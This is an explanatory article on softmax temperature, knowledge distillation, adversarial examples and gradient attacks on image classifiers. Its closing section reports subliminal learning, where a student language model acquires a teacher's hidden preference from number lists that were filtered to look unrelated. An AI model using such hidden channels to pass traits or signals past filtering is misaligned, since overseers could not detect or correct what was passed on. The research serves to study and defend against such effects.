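# Dark knowledge in softmax outputs and robustness to adversarial examples

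## Softmax outputs, temperature and adversarial examples

A neural network that sorts images into classes gives every class a probability, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. The probabilities of the other classes are often tiny, but their relative sizes reflect which classes the network treats as similar. For a photograph of a cat, a network may give 5% to "dog" and less than 1% to "truck", because it has learned to treat cats as more like dogs than like trucks. Geoffrey Hinton called this information dark knowledge.

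Such networks are also easy to fool. Someone who can inspect a network can change its answer by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers have tried to prevent this by working on the output probabilities. They have trained networks on softer labels, softened the outputs, replaced the output layer, or let the network decline an input. Many of the results looked excellent at first, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) observed that later work quickly overturned most published defences, whose own tests had been wrong or incomplete. A reported gain may therefore mean that the network is harder to fool, or only that the attack used in the test no longer works on it.

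### Logits, softmax and temperature

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it with a temperature $T$ that first divides every logit:

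$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. The probabilities depend on the logits only through their differences, since $p_i/p_j = \exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$. Raising $T$ brings this ratio closer to 1.

Suppose the photograph of the cat produces logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At $T=1$ the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 156.8, so the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%. At $T=5$ the logits become 1, 0.4 and 0, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.49 and 1, and the probabilities are about 52%, 29% and 19%.

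| $T$ | Cat (logit 5) | Dog (logit 2) | Truck (logit 0) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 52.2% | 28.6% | 19.2% | 1.01 |
| 20 | 37.9% | 32.6% | 29.5% | 1.09 |

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$ for $K$ classes, when all classes are equally probable. With three classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.10, which the example almost reaches at $T=20$.

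Training compares the output $p$ with a label $y$, which is also a distribution over the classes. A hard label puts all probability on one class. A soft label spreads it, for instance 90% cat, 8% dog and 2% truck. In distillation, where one network learns to match another's outputs, the soft labels come from the other network. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy:

$$H(y,p) = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

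For a hard label this reduces to minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. In the example at $T=1$ the loss is 0.05 if the label is "cat" and 3.05 if it is "dog". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that the network can do something about:

$$\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,p) = \sum_i y_i \log\frac{y_i}{p_i} = H(y,p) - H(y)$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. When the labels are fixed, $H(y)$ is constant, so minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence.

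With a hard label, the loss approaches zero only as the logit gaps grow without limit. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network which already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. With the soft label of 90% cat, 8% dog and 2% truck, the loss is lowest at finite gaps, about 2.4 between cat and dog and 3.8 between cat and truck, and any further confidence raises the loss.

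### Softening a finished network changes none of its decisions

The cat comes first, the dog second and the truck last in every row of the table, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number and then exponentiating them preserves their order. Guo and colleagues relied on this when they used temperature to correct overconfident networks after training. For one 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a single well-chosen $T$ cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points without changing the accuracy.

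Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that for a fixed input the entropy never falls as $T$ rises. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$ is $-\beta$ times the variance of the logits under the tempered distribution, and a variance cannot be negative. They also recall an older result that the tempered distribution is the closest one to the original, in KL divergence, among all distributions with the same entropy. Their new theorem is that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the winning class, apart from shifts common to all the logits, which softmax ignores.

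An altered image that fools a network at $T=1$ also fools it at every other temperature, so softening the outputs does not change the set of inputs that fool the network. A gain in robustness must therefore come from training, which changes the logits, or from a rule that rejects some inputs. Without either, the softer or sharper outputs may only have made it harder for an attacker to find adversarial inputs that still exist.

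### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images deliberately altered to make a network misclassify them. They looked for the smallest change $r$, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign the image $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but an approximate search succeeded for every network and sample they tried.

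Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size brought its accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that requires only a weighted sum. If a score is the sum of $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$, an attacker can raise it by $\varepsilon m n$ by moving every value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of average size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per value, the score rises by about 10.5, more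 than three times the gap between cat and dog in the example above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by about 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them nearly linear because they are then easier to train.

To measure robustness, an evaluator has to state what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues call this statement the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker's capability is normally limited by a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so an altered input $x'$ counts only if its distance from the original, $D(x,x')$, is at most $\varepsilon$. Three distance measures are common.

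- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.
- The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values have changed, whatever the size of each change.

A common $\ell_\infty$ budget for small colour photographs is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, so a robust accuracy figure means little without both. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that budgets of this kind match real threats poorly, since a real attacker may rotate an image or replace it. They defend the practice by arguing that a network that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

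In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the white-box setting as the most common test, because it permits the strongest attacks and therefore measures a defence most accurately. Secrecy is a poor substitute for robustness because the protection disappears once the secret leaks.

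An attacker without access can also exploit transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. When Szegedy and colleagues built examples against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, 20.3% of them also fooled a network with layers of 100 units. In the opposite direction, the rate was only 6.6%. Random noise of somewhat greater size fooled the smaller network in 0% of cases. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the quirks of a single training run are unlikely to explain it.

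These failures matter for AI alignment as well as security. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a network which sorts natural photographs of birds correctly may have learned a different category from the one people mean, one that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. Natural images would seldom expose the difference. The danger grows if an AI system uses a learned judgment of what is good to guide a search through a vast number of options, because the search may settle on unnatural inputs where that judgment is wrong. The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 over whether training could remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected that a powerful intelligence would always be able to find more of them, while Christiano guessed that a large enough network with enough data could learn to avoid them.

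### How gradient attacks find them

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. In both cases the calculation starts at the logits. Hinton and colleagues give the gradient of the cross-entropy there as the difference between output and target probabilities, divided by $T$. At $T=1$, with a label $y$ as the target, it is

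$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

For the cat photograph with a hard label this comes to $-0.053$ for cat, $+0.047$ for dog and $+0.006$ for truck. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for passing gradients through a network, then carries these three numbers back to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i = -\sum_{i \neq c} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_c - z_i)$$

where $c$ is the correct class. The bracket on the right is a margin, the gap between the correct logit and another one. An attack that climbs the loss therefore shrinks the margins, and the probability of each losing class sets the weight on its margin. In the example the cat–dog margin gets about seven times the weight of the cat–truck margin. The small probabilities thus help to choose the direction of the attack.

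The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets each pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the best attack would be to change each one by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, FGSM raised the error of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

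Real networks curve, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This is a reasonable reading of the experiment, though the experiment covered only a handful of images and the networks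 they trained themselves.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Mądry and colleagues turned the attack into a training method by writing both sides as one problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$S$ is the set of changes within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging change $\delta$, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low despite it. In practice the defender uses adversarial training, running PGD against the current network on each batch of training images and training on the results.

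The strength of the inner attack matters a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained with FGSM and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, FGSM-trained networks had no robustness against PGD. The networks had adapted to the narrow set of examples that a one-step attack produces.

Training against PGD held up better. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored as follows on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

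| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The weights are the same in every row. A tester who used only the ordinarily trained copy would have reported almost no loss of accuracy and overstated the network's robustness by 40 percentage points. The first row also shows the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since a similar network reached 95.2% after ordinary training.

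Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples still exist but gradients no longer lead an attack to them. Measured robust accuracy then rises, although an attacker who searches in another way can fool the network as easily as before. Temperature alone can produce gradient masking. At $T=0.01$ the cat network makes the same decisions, but the probability of "dog" is $e^{-300}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The difference $p - y$ is then zero for every class, which gives FGSM and PGD no direction to move in. An attacker who knows about the setting can recover the gradient by putting $T$ back to 1. This is the simplest form of adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

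Gradient masking has been common in published work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks within each defence's own threat model broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD, which was among the nine, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the figure Mądry and colleagues had reported. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found significant masking in a newer defence, and two existing tests would have revealed it.

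## What the small probabilities carry

Hard labels contain no information about which wrong answers are nearly right, yet a network trained on them learns to rank every wrong answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". They took these ratios as evidence of how a network generalises to images it has never seen. Distillation can pass this information, called dark knowledge, from a teacher network to a student.

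The ratios also differ between images of the same class. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of $10^{-6}$ for 3 and $10^{-9}$ for 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. Both have the hard label "2", but their soft labels differ because the first looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7. Dark knowledge describes individual inputs as well as classes, so a fixed table of class similarities could not replace it.

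### Why a student needs softened outputs

*Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, uses the example of a photograph of a dog and an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. The first three rows below come from the slides. The slides' softened figures are only illustrative and don't add up to one, so the last row gives an exact calculation.

| | Cow | Dog | Cat | Car |
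|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble output at $T=1$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | $10^{-9}$ |
| Softened output on the slide | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Exact softmax at $T=5$ | 0.037 | 0.580 | 0.374 | 0.009 |

At $T=1$, the ensemble's output for this dog already gives cow a thousand times the probability of car. A student trained on that row would hardly learn this ratio, because the cross-entropy weights each class by its probability in the label. If a student reproduced the row perfectly but swapped cow and car, its loss would rise by 0.000007 at $T=1$ and by 0.039 at $T=5$, about 5,600 times as much. Softening gives the small probabilities enough weight in the loss for the student to learn from them, though it adds no information to the teacher's output.

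Rich Caruana and his collaborators had earlier avoided the problem by training a small model to match the teacher's logits instead of its softmax outputs, using the squared difference as the loss.

### The distillation loss

To distil a network, the trainer first runs a set of inputs through the teacher at a high temperature and stores the outputs as soft labels. The student then learns to match them with its own softmax at the same temperature. After training, the student goes back to $T=1$. If the correct answers are known, a second term can include them:

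$$L = \lambda\,H\big(y,\,p^{(1)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\big(t^{(T)},\,p^{(T)}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the hard label, $t^{(T)}$ is the teacher's output at temperature $T$, and $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(T)}$ are the student's outputs at temperatures 1 and $T$, computed from the same logits. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the hard label. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard labels than on the soft ones. They kept the hard labels because a small student usually cannot match its teacher exactly, and it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer.

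The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance. As in the previous section, the gradient of the soft term at a student logit is $(p_i - t_i)/T$. A high temperature pulls both distributions towards the uniform one, so $p_i - t_i$ also shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, and the gradient shrinks as $1/T^2$. Without the correction, the gradient at $T=20$ would be about 400 times smaller, and the hard labels would dominate training.

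### Why high temperatures amount to matching logits

At a high enough temperature, distillation becomes the method Caruana's group had used. Let $z_i$ be the student's logits, $v_i$ the teacher's logits and $K$ the number of classes.

1. In the gradient $(p_i - t_i)/T$, the student's probability is $p_i = e^{z_i/T}/\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, and the teacher's probability is $t_i = e^{v_i/T}/\sum_j e^{v_j/T}$.

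2. If $T$ is large compared with the logits, every exponent is close to zero, and $e^x \approx 1 + x$ for small $x$. This gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1 + z_i/T}{K + \sum_j z_j/T} - \frac{1 + v_i/T}{K + \sum_j v_j/T}\right)$$

3. Softmax ignores any shift common to all the logits, so each set can be shifted until it sums to zero. Both denominators then equal $K$.

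4. The two ones cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{KT^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

Apart from the constant $1/KT^2$, this is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2$, the squared difference between the logits. The factor $T^2$ in the loss cancels the remaining dependence on temperature. The approximation is already good at $T=20$ for the cat photograph in the previous section, giving 37.8% cat, 32.8% dog and 29.4% truck, where the exact figures are 37.9%, 32.6% and 29.5%.

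At high temperatures the student has to match all of the teacher's logits equally well, including the very negative ones, while at lower temperatures the loss gives little weight to logits far below the average. Hinton and colleagues noted that the very negative logits may be mostly noise, because ordinary training hardly constrains them, but may also contain useful knowledge. In experiments on MNIST, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a very small student learns better when it ignores some of the information in the teacher's logits.

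### What distilled students learned

For the main MNIST experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and shifted the training digits by up to two pixels. The large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits, while a smaller network with two layers of 800 units and ordinary training made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at $T=20$, it made 74 errors, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap. It had seen no shifted digits, so it must have learned some tolerance to shifts from the soft labels. The comparison somewhat favours distillation, because the 146-error network was trained without regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), and another regulariser might have removed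 some of the same errors.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because the constant that the network adds to the logit for 3 was far too low. After they raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the increase that gave the best result on the test set, so 98.6% is somewhat optimistic. But changing one constant cannot teach a network the shape of a 3. The student had learned it from images of other digits, through the small probabilities of 3 in their soft labels. A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 86.8% of all test digits right after a similar correction.

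The speech experiment used a network with 85 million parameters that assigned short frames of sound to 14,000 classes. Trained with hard labels on all the data, about 700 million examples, it classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. With hard labels on 3% of the data, accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply as training continued. With soft labels on the same 3%, accuracy settled at 57.0% without early stopping. The soft labels came from a teacher trained on the full dataset, however, so they included information from the other 97%. The experiment shows that soft labels can convey much of what a teacher has learned, but it doesn't show that 3% of the data is enough to train such a model without a teacher.

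Distillation also compressed an ensemble of ten speech networks, which differed only in their starting weights, into a single student. The ensemble's averaged predictions reached 61.1% accuracy, and the student's reached 60.8%.

### Class similarity, regularisation or example weighting

In their paper, Hinton and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to the similarities recorded in soft labels. In the slides, they also call soft targets "a VERY good regularizer" because such targets prevent a model from being too sure. The slides contain some evidence that a strong teacher is unnecessary. Ten small MNIST networks averaged 158 errors when trained separately, and 126 when each also had to match the average output of all ten as they trained.

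In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) tested another possibility, that soft labels merely weight the training examples. The gradient at the correct class's logit is $p_c - 1$ with a hard label and $p_c - t_c$ with a soft label, where $p_c$ and $t_c$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that class. If the student's probability is 0.5, the gradient is $-0.5$ with a hard label, $-0.4$ when the teacher's probability is 0.9, and $-0.1$ when it is 0.6. Examples therefore count for less when the teacher assigns a lower probability to the correct class.

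The experimenters trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, so compression could play no part. One group of students learned from the full soft labels. A second group learned from soft labels in which all but the highest probability had been shuffled, which preserved the values but destroyed the information about which class each belonged to. The third group learned from hard labels, with each example weighted by the teacher's highest probability. All the networks were DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, and the table gives their test error on CIFAR-100.

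| Network | Teacher | Full soft labels | Shuffled losing classes | Example weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

On average, full soft labels lowered the error by 0.99 percentage points, shuffled soft labels by 0.38 and example weights by 0.11. Example weighting thus explains little of the gain. More than half of the gain disappeared when the probabilities no longer matched their classes, which supports the similarity explanation, but the gain that remained after shuffling must have another source. The differences are small for a test set of 10,000 images, but full soft labels did best in every row.

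Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, put much more weight on regularisation. They observed that distillation and label smoothing, which mixes each hard label with the uniform distribution, have nearly the same loss:

$$L_{\text{smoothing}} = (1-\alpha)H(y,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$$

$$L_{\text{distillation}} = (1-\alpha)H(y,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t^{(T)}\,\|\,p^{(T)}\big)$$

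The first loss uses the uniform distribution $u$, and the second replaces it with the teacher's output. Distillation is therefore label smoothing with a learned distribution. If distillation helps mainly by regularising the student, a bad teacher should help nearly as much as a good one. Yuan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, as the student.

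| Teacher of MobileNetV2 | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, hard labels | – | 68.38% |
| None, label smoothing | – | 69.32% |
| ResNet18 after one pass through the data | 15.48% | 70.65% |
| Hand-made teacher | 100% | 70.88% |
| Fully trained ResNet18 | 75.87% | 71.05% |

The roles could also be reversed. When the weaker MobileNetV2 taught ResNet18, the larger network's accuracy rose by 1.41 points.

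The poorly trained teacher is weaker evidence than it seems. Guessing among 100 classes gives 1% accuracy, so a network at 15.48% has learned a good deal, and its outputs may already roughly reflect which classes look alike. The hand-made teacher is a better test because it gives the correct class 99% and divides the rest equally, which leaves no similarity information. Its student still came within 0.17 points of the best. The high-temperature derivation helps explain why this teacher works. Yuan and colleagues softened its output at $T=20$ or more, where distillation roughly amounts to matching logits. The student therefore learns to keep every margin near $\ln 9801 \approx 9.2$, while hard labels alone would push the margins up without limit.

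Regularisation cannot explain how a student recognised 3s it had never seen, though. A hand-made teacher would assign 3 the same small probability for every image of another digit, and a student could learn nothing about the shape of a 3 from a constant. The two sets of results are consistent if what a student gains from soft labels depends on what its own data lack. MobileNetV2 had the complete training set with correct labels, so limiting its confidence provided most of the benefit it could get. The MNIST student had no examples of a 3, so it could learn the shape only from information in the soft labels.

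A better teacher also does not always produce a better student. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained ResNet18 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and got an error of 30.24% without a teacher. Teachers with errors of 30.24%, 26.70% and 23.85% produced students with errors of 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%. Student error rose as the teachers improved, and all three students did worse than the network trained without a teacher. When Cho and Hariharan switched to hard labels alone partway through training, all three students did better than that network, but the most accurate teacher still had the least accurate student.

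One possible explanation is that large teachers are so confident that their outputs resemble hard labels. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) found that larger teachers give less varied probabilities to the losing classes, although large and small teachers treat broadly the same classes as similar. Cho and Hariharan found that raising the temperature did not solve the problem, and concluded that a small student lacks the capacity to imitate a very large teacher.

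### Students often fail to match their teachers

Students with the same architecture as their teachers also fail to match them, so lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished fidelity, which is how closely a student reproduces its teacher's predictions, from generalisation, which is how well it classifies new data. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They distilled a 20-layer network into another with the same architecture on CIFAR-100. After 300 passes through the data, the student chose the same class as its teacher for only 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, it did so for 83.3%.

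A perfect solution exists in this case, since the student could adopt the teacher's weights. To find out why training misses it, Stanton and colleagues started students from mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, the student settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. They concluded that the student has enough capacity but the optimiser gets stuck. High agreement is easier to reach on small problems. On MNIST, with enough images, a simple network agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on more than 99% of test digits.

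Higher fidelity to the teacher did not always make a student more accurate. When Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set of a 56-layer student, the student matched its single teacher more closely but became less accurate on new images. A student that copies its teacher perfectly cannot surpass it, and the students in the born-again experiments improved on their teachers only because they did not copy them exactly. But when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks and much better than the student, fidelity and accuracy rose together. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between a student language model's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

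A student's agreement with its teacher can also be misleading, since two accurate networks agree on many images even when neither has learned from the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained students on the outputs of unrelated teachers. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Adversarial examples give a more sensitive test of what a student has learned from its teacher. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) distilled ResNet50 into ResNet18 and deliberately kept students that were no more accurate than an independently trained ResNet18. One student scored 69.23%, against 70.03% for the independent network. Adversarial images made for ResNet50 fooled the distilled students more often than the independent network, so distillation had transferred some of the teacher's weaknesses without improving accuracy.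 The test does not measure how the students would fare against an attack aimed directly at them.

### Soft labels can leak what a teacher memorised

In photographs, class similarity and the teacher's other knowledge are hard to separate. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed the similarity by giving random inputs random labels. The teacher can then only memorise, and a student should be unable to predict the labels of examples it has not seen. They trained students on the teacher's soft labels for part of the data and tested the students on the rest.

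The simplest case has two classes and a linear teacher with $d$ weights. Each soft label reveals the teacher's logit for one input, and each logit gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights. With $d$ independent equations, a student can solve for the weights exactly and then reproduce every answer the teacher memorised. Hard labels give only the sign of each logit. A linear teacher can memorise about $2d$ random labels, and a student that sees 80% of the memorised examples has enough equations once there are $1.25d$ of them. In experiments with 1,600 weights, students correctly labelled at least 99% of the 20% they had not seen once the teacher had memorised about $1.26d$ examples.

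Leakage was less complete in larger models. Behrens and Zdeborová trained GPT-2, an early language model, to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students trained on soft labels at $T=20$ had the following accuracy on sequences that only the teacher had seen.

| Share of the sequences shown to the student | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
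| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. The smallest probabilities mattered here. In a simpler network, setting the lowest values in each soft label to zero reduced the student's accuracy on held-out data.

Temperature had a large effect on what students learned. In one experiment, small transformers were trained to do modular addition by teachers that had memorised sums without finding the rule. At $T=10$, the students recovered sums that the teachers had memorised but the students had never seen, in some cases all of them, but did no better than the teachers on new sums. At $T=0.1$, where soft labels are almost hard, the students no longer depended on the teachers and could sometimes discover the rule themselves.

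All the data were synthetic, so these results don't establish how much a large model trained on natural data would leak. They do show that soft labels can carry more than class similarity, since randomly assigned classes have no similarities, and can do more than regularise, since limiting confidence cannot reveal a random label. With enough soft labels, a student can reconstruct the teacher's whole function, including its outputs for inputs missing from the student's data.

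### Subliminal learning

A student can even acquire a skill or preference from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect as subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. In their MNIST experiment, each network has ten logits for the digits and three auxiliary logits with no meaning. The teacher trains only on the digit logits. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match its three auxiliary logits on images of pure noise, so it never sees digits, labels or the teacher's digit probabilities. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student still classified more than 50% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

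In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times and got an average of 55.28%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

The shared starting point explains the effect. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights and $\Delta$ the change that training on digits makes to the teacher's weights. For a small change, the teacher's auxiliary outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step on the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

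$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and normally moves partly in the same direction. If the teacher took a single step down its digit loss, the student's step lowers that loss too. The argument fails for a student with different initial weights, because the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's for reasons unrelated to digits.

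The argument covers only the first step of training, so Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient throughout training with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. This weak but persistent alignment caused the student to learn digit classification. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component at each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, about the level of guessing, while the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before.

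Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extended the mathematics to many steps and tested the role of the starting weights. Their student reached 75.16% accuracy with the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% with different ones. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of auxiliary outputs grew from one and levelled off between five and ten. The student learned more from noise images than from real digits, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating a wider range of the network's internal features.

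In the distillation experiments of Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, sharing the teacher's initial weights made almost no difference. Students that started with those weights agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, and students that started with random weights agreed on 77.2%. Both groups were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the actual classes on real photographs, so they could learn the task from those probabilities whatever their initial weights. In the MNIST experiment, only the shared initial weights connect the auxiliary logits to the digits.

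Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in language models. For example, they instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and trained a student on the rest, and the student began to name cats as its favourite animal. Li and colleagues got the same result with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. The student named cats in 3.1% of answers before training and 91.1% afterwards, compared with 2.9% for a student whose teacher had no preference.

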